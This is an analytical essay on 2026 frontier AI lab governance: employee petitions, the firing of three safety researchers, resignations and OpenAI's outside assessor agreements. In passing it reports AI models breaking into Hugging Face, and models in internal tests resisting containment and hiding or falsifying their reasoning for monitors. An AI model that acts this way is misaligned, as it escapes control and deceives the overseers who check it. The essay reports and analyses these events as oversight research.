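On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

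The signatories wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. The Decoder pointed out that they weren't calling for a stop or a pause.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first evening, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386. In October, she and two colleagues wrote that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI.

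That is about 3.8 percent of OpenAI's staff, if the company had the 10,473 employees that Andrew Trask found on LinkedIn. In November 2023, 97 percent of the staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes Trask's figures, which put Anthropic's share at 9.8 percent on the first day. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier AI companies. But Trask counted more than 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation alone, so the share would be about 5 percent at most. All these shares are rough, because LinkedIn doesn't give an exact count of employees.

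The fall from 97 to 3.8 percent exaggerates the difference between the two OpenAI letters. The company had grown to more than 13 times its 2023 size, and 394 signatures was still more than half the number on the earlier letter. The signatories also included people OpenAI would find hard to replace, such as technical leads in pretraining. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain all signed. At Anthropic, the signatories ranged from Dario Amodei to a recruiter and an account executive. Many of these people were not safety staff.

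Both companies endorsed the petition. Anthropic said it supported a statement that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

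The 2026 signatories addressed their petition to the government, so it carried no threat to resign. Such a threat needs a demand that the employer can refuse and a loss to the employer if it does. OpenAI staff made one in 2023, when they demanded that the directors resign and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. The 2026 signatories didn't say they would do anything if the government refused, and Altman and Amodei could agree with the whole petition and keep training models.

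Even an explicit threat from the same people might not have spread. In the invented example about Microsoft's job offer, staying was worth 40 to an employee if nobody left. If 3.8 percent of her colleagues left, she would follow them only for an outside job worth more than 38.7, almost as good as the one she had.

The petition may have mattered in other ways. Employees learned how many colleagues, including some of their bosses, shared their worry. The request also came from people who build the models, so it was harder for the government to dismiss it as the view of outsiders. If Washington had responded with rules for every company, executives would have lost the main reason they give for not slowing down alone.

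Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the text was "softpedaling". He complained that phrases like "emerging risks" could refer to today's break-ins or to human extinction. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without sharing one view of the danger. But the ambiguity also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signatory would do in a dispute over a particular model.

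### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers. In passages quoted by thezvi, the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It also said nobody had lost a job for raising safety concerns.

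The three were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of the safety organization Apollo Research, had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and, by the researchers' account, coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular.

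Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that they published on 8 October. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. By their account, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on. They said Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood and had needed close contact with METR to build trust.

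Balesni was in contact with outsiders about monitorability, the ability to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

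Wang's case instead involved an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She wrote that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that the department didn't. Her phone combined her inbox with the executive's, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

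The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about less monitorable model designs, which they said had damaged their own work. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was the email. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

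OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reprinted in full. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith.

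In the statement, the research leaders said that many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside evaluators, and that the company was finalizing contracts with assessors and was committed to embedding them. They agreed that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They didn't want a public back-and-forth about individual employees. The statement doesn't mention METR, the email access or the leak. A spokesperson told Forlini that the company had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

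The main disagreement is whether the policies were "clear" or still being written. Both descriptions could be partly right. OpenAI might have had a plain rule against sharing certain documents but no settled rule about what Korbak could tell investigators the company had invited. An outsider would need the policies in force that summer and the researchers' messages to judge this, and neither side published them in these exchanges. OpenAI also didn't say what the further breach of trust was, which of the three it concerned, or whether anyone outside the company received something they should not have.

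The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI punished them for their views. All three had publicly criticized the pace or safety of AI development, but hundreds of other OpenAI employees had signed the same petition as Wang, including some who ran the company's research. Korbak had posted that he was glad to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI hasn't shown that the violations were serious enough to justify dismissing three people at once, though privacy and employment law may limit what it can disclose. thezvi adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed earlier, says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse.

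The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe than on what happened. In the example about the Superalignment team, each of 25 people had a 10 percent chance of noticing and reporting a skipped test, which gave a 93 percent chance that at least one would. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one reports it falls to 72 percent, about the same as if 13 of the 25 people had left.

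The three former employees asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess. OpenAI's statement of 9 October contained no such rules. Publishing them would help even if the dismissals were fully justified, because researchers who knew what was allowed would have less reason to avoid permitted work with these organizations.

### Two resignations with different reasons

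Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, three weeks before the dismissals at OpenAI became public. He had worked on pretraining at the two companies for three years, so he belonged to the product side by the definition used here. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

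Coxon objected more to the AI race than to Anthropic's conduct in it. In an interview relayed by the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He thought the company's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

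In the thread announcing his departure, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing anyway, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right about Anthropic, more evidence of danger might make its leaders hurry, since the more dangerous the technology seems, the more reason they have to want a careful company to develop it first.

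Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest after six, so he gave up stock in a company that was about to go public. That makes it harder to argue that he was exaggerating the technology's power to raise the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. It was probably easier for a senior employee to say this in public at a company whose chief executive was about to publish an essay calling for a slower pace.

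David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. Robinson said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic.

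Robinson objected to OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. After the 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI had made roughly the opposite argument, that some faults only become visible in real use. Both arguments can be true of a flattering chatbot, but a model that breaks into other companies may do its damage before anybody can withdraw it.

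Unlike Coxon, Robinson did not see rules or laws as the main remedy. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones. OpenAI responded that it was working more with outside evaluators, catching bad behaviour earlier in training, and pausing or holding back models when it needed to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

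Neither man seems to have offered to stay if his employer changed something specific. They used their resignations to persuade the public and their former colleagues, as Leike had in 2024. Coxon's announcement succeeded as publicity, drawing more than 115 million views, but his resignation also left Anthropic with one fewer pretraining researcher who wanted the industry to slow down.

### Assessors as outside allies

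Bendor and Hammond's first reason why a leader might have to bargain with a subordinate was that the subordinate could have allies outside the hierarchy, and an independent assessor can be one. OpenAI can end an assessor's contract but can't dismiss its staff or deny them promotion. When an internal evaluator says a safeguard doesn't work, a product manager may put it down to excessive caution, but that will be harder if an outside group reaches the same conclusion and can publish it.

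Outside researchers are useful allies only if they can find things out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

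On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, after Amodei had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The terms below come from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, as quoted by thezvi and Mother Jones.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
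| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of the monitors is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

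OpenAI will provide some unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records, depending on the task. Apollo's agreement has the most detailed publication rules. Apollo will write two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

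This last rule gives Apollo some bargaining power, because readers will see that OpenAI refused. But OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Critics compared these terms with the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR the assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers thought Altman's promise was being walked back. Balesni said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors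 negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that OpenAI and other companies signed in September. thezvi noted that the company didn't mention Altman's promise.

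The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, since an employee can usually message a colleague without the company's approval. But the access is still more than an outsider normally gets, and a company has good reasons to protect its source code and model weights. Mother Jones was harsher than NPR, and it disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI.

The rule about conversations matters most to a safety researcher looking for an ally. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a problem with Apollo privately. The rule took effect weeks after Korbak said he had lost his job over his contacts with METR.

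Assessors can still help without such conversations. Suppose five employees together have a 41 percent chance of exposing a skipped test, as in the Superalignment example. An assessor who would independently find it half the time raises the chance to 70 percent. If half of those discoveries depend on people or files that OpenAI doesn't let the assessor see, the chance is 56 percent. A 6-week review would then be worth accepting if exposure delayed the company by the equivalent of at least 11 weeks or so. That threshold would be nearly 15 weeks without an assessor and 8.5 with a well-informed one.

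California sued OpenAI in the same week. Its attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI cannot choose the state's lawyers or approve their questions. The Musk lawsuit had already produced testimony about the Deployment Safety Board that no assessor had published, but that testimony came years after the events.

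### What unnamed employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors.

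The sources described a debate over whether to keep the best models internal or stop training new ones. Some people wanted to offer customers products for business, science or mathematics while keeping the most capable systems internal. Others thought researchers could solve the control problem, which would make both restrictions temporary. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

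An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility also covered training and its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its pretraining delay. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that the debate was taking place.

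Readers can't tell how common these views were. According to Trask's LinkedIn figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees. Some of the options came from sources outside the companies, and Mills doesn't say how many sources worked at each company, how many belonged to safety teams, or how many supported each option. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a reporter than colleagues who think the safeguards are adequate. The headline describes models as too powerful to ever release, which is a stronger claim than the sources made, since some sources thought the problem was fixable.

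Still, employees have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially after the October dismissals, and others had said similar things under their own names. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Pachocki had publicly proposed limits two days before the article appeared, and Altman called his proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks earlier.

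The default favours employees who want to keep a model inside the company, because they need only prevent approval of its launch. Those who want training to end need executives to order a halt.
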